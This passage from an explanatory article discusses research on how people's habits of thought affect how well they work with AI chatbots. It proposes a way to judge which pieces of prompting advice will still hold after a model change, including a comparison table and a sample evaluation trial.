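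People with higher ratings did better with AI, but not clearly better alone. The statistical model estimates that someone who showed no signs of this thinking would gain nothing measurable from the AI. The AI also gave a person better replies on questions where they showed more of this thinking than they usually did. A fixed trait, such as years of experience with chatbots, can't explain that variation within one person's work.

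But the ratings come from the same messages that the AI answered. A clear message might earn a high rating and a good reply even if its writer never thought about what the AI knew. The researchers controlled for the messages' length, readability and spelling, but acknowledge that they still can't establish the cause. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning participants to one of two tasks before each question. Half would write down what the AI can't know, and the other half would spend the same time rereading the question.

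### Would the skill survive a change of model?

Each person in ChatBench used only one model, so the results can't show whether people who work well with GPT-4o would also work well with Llama. There is some evidence that the skill carries over between different kinds of question. The researchers estimated it separately on questions that the AI could and could not solve alone, and the two estimates had a correlation of 0.80.

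Some parts of the skill probably last longer than others. Knowing that GPT-4o makes mistakes with long sums may not help with another model, but the habit of asking what the AI can't see could be useful with any model, or with a new colleague.

Two experiments would help to separate these. In the first, each person would work alone and with two models, in random order and on different questions. A high correlation between people's ability with one model and their ability with the other, after allowing for solo ability, would mean that the same people do well with both. In the second, some people would use an old model for a month before moving to a new one, while others would start on the new one. If the first group did better on the new model from the outset, that would mean experience transfers, whereas a worse start would mean old habits interfere.

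Relearning may be quick in any case. In the image experiment, people adapted to DALL-E 3 in one session of about 22 minutes, and Jahani and colleagues found no clear difference in how much weaker and stronger performers benefited. But after each attempt, participants saw how close they were to the target, and few jobs offer such quick feedback.

### A test for advice

Nobody has time to test every habit on every new model, so it would help to know which ones to suspect. One way is to ask why a piece of advice works and whether a new model could make that reason false. Four kinds of reason should outlast a model:

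- *Private knowledge.* No model knows what is only in somebody's head.
- *The cost of checking.* Finding out whether a result is right takes time or evidence, and how much depends largely on the work.
- *Shared errors.* Judgments based on the same evidence or from the same source tend to be wrong together.
- *Liability.* Laws and contracts determine who pays for a mistake.

These facts can also change. A company may give an agent access to its files, a proof checker may make checking easy, or a parliament may change the law. But somebody has to decide on each change, and the people affected can usually see it happen. A model's weakness, by contrast, can disappear in an update that its users never hear about.

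A team can apply the test to single lines of a prompt. In its new prompt, Tursio tells the model to return an empty list when a question contains no filters. The surrounding software needs an answer in that form, so the line should stay useful with any model. Tursio also tells the model to infer columns that the question doesn't name. GPT-4.1 needed that instruction because it takes requests literally, but a later model might not need it. If the team records the reason for each line, it will know which lines to try deleting after the next model change.

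### Six common pieces of advice

| Advice | Why it works | Could a new model change that? | Should it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the AI what only you know | Private knowledge | No, unless it gains access to the information | Yes |
| Tell it to reason step by step | Some models answer too hastily | Yes | No |
| Treat the first answer as a draft | First answers are often poor, and a draft may remind you of something you left out | The first reason, yes; the second, no | In part |
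| Check important figures outside the chat | A model's second answer shares errors with its first | No | Yes |
| Leave tasks that need judgment to people | The model does them badly | Yes | No |
| Have a named person approve anything that commits the company | Liability | No | Yes |

Anthropic's AI Fluency Index advises treating the first answer as a draft. If a new model's first draft is acceptable 95% of the time, asking for another would usually waste the manager's time and might make a good report worse. But she may realize only when reading the draft that she forgot to mention the new shop in Berlin, a fact no model could have supplied. With a better model, she should still check the first draft for missing facts, but she shouldn't ask for a second one out of habit.

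The advice about judgment shows why one has to examine the reason for advice, not its wording. If the advice comes from the jagged frontier experiment, it describes a model from 2023, and the manager should test it again. But she may write the recommendation herself because she has to defend it before the board, or because a junior colleague is learning by helping her. Both of those reasons still hold when a new model writes better recommendations.

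Even when advice carries over to a new model, the amount of checking or explaining it calls for can change. The number of figures worth checking outside the chat depends on how often the model gets them wrong. GPT-4 inferred some of what Tursio's users left unsaid, but GPT-4.1 needed explicit instructions, so a model change can increase the amount of explanation needed as well as reduce it.

### Finding out whether the test works

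The test for advice is a proposal, and nobody has checked its predictions yet. It fits the failures at Tursio, but explanations are easy to find once the result is known. People can also invent a lasting reason for almost any habit. For example, someone who says "please" to a chatbot might argue that politeness makes her think more carefully about what she wants.

Researchers could test whether the reason behind a piece of advice predicts if it will still help when the model changes. They could collect 30 common pieces of advice and have several people classify each one, without seeing any results, as depending on a lasting fact or on a model's weakness. They would then measure how much each piece helps on five models, including some released after the classification. If advice in the lasting group kept its benefit no more often than the rest, the classification would be useless for predicting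 what carries over.

The manager can run a smaller trial when her own model changes. Suppose she keeps 100 short tasks from old reports, along with a standard for what passes, and gets these results:

| Model | Prompt | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Bare request | 45 |
| Old | Her usual prompt | 60 |
| New | Bare request | 74 |
| New | Her usual prompt | 75 |
| New | A prompt revised for the new model | 85 |

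Her usual prompt added 15 passes on the old model but only one on the new, which could be chance. The revised prompt passes ten more tasks than the usual one, but the gain may be smaller on other tasks if she wrote it by studying these 100. She should therefore set aside some tasks before revising and use them only for the final comparison.
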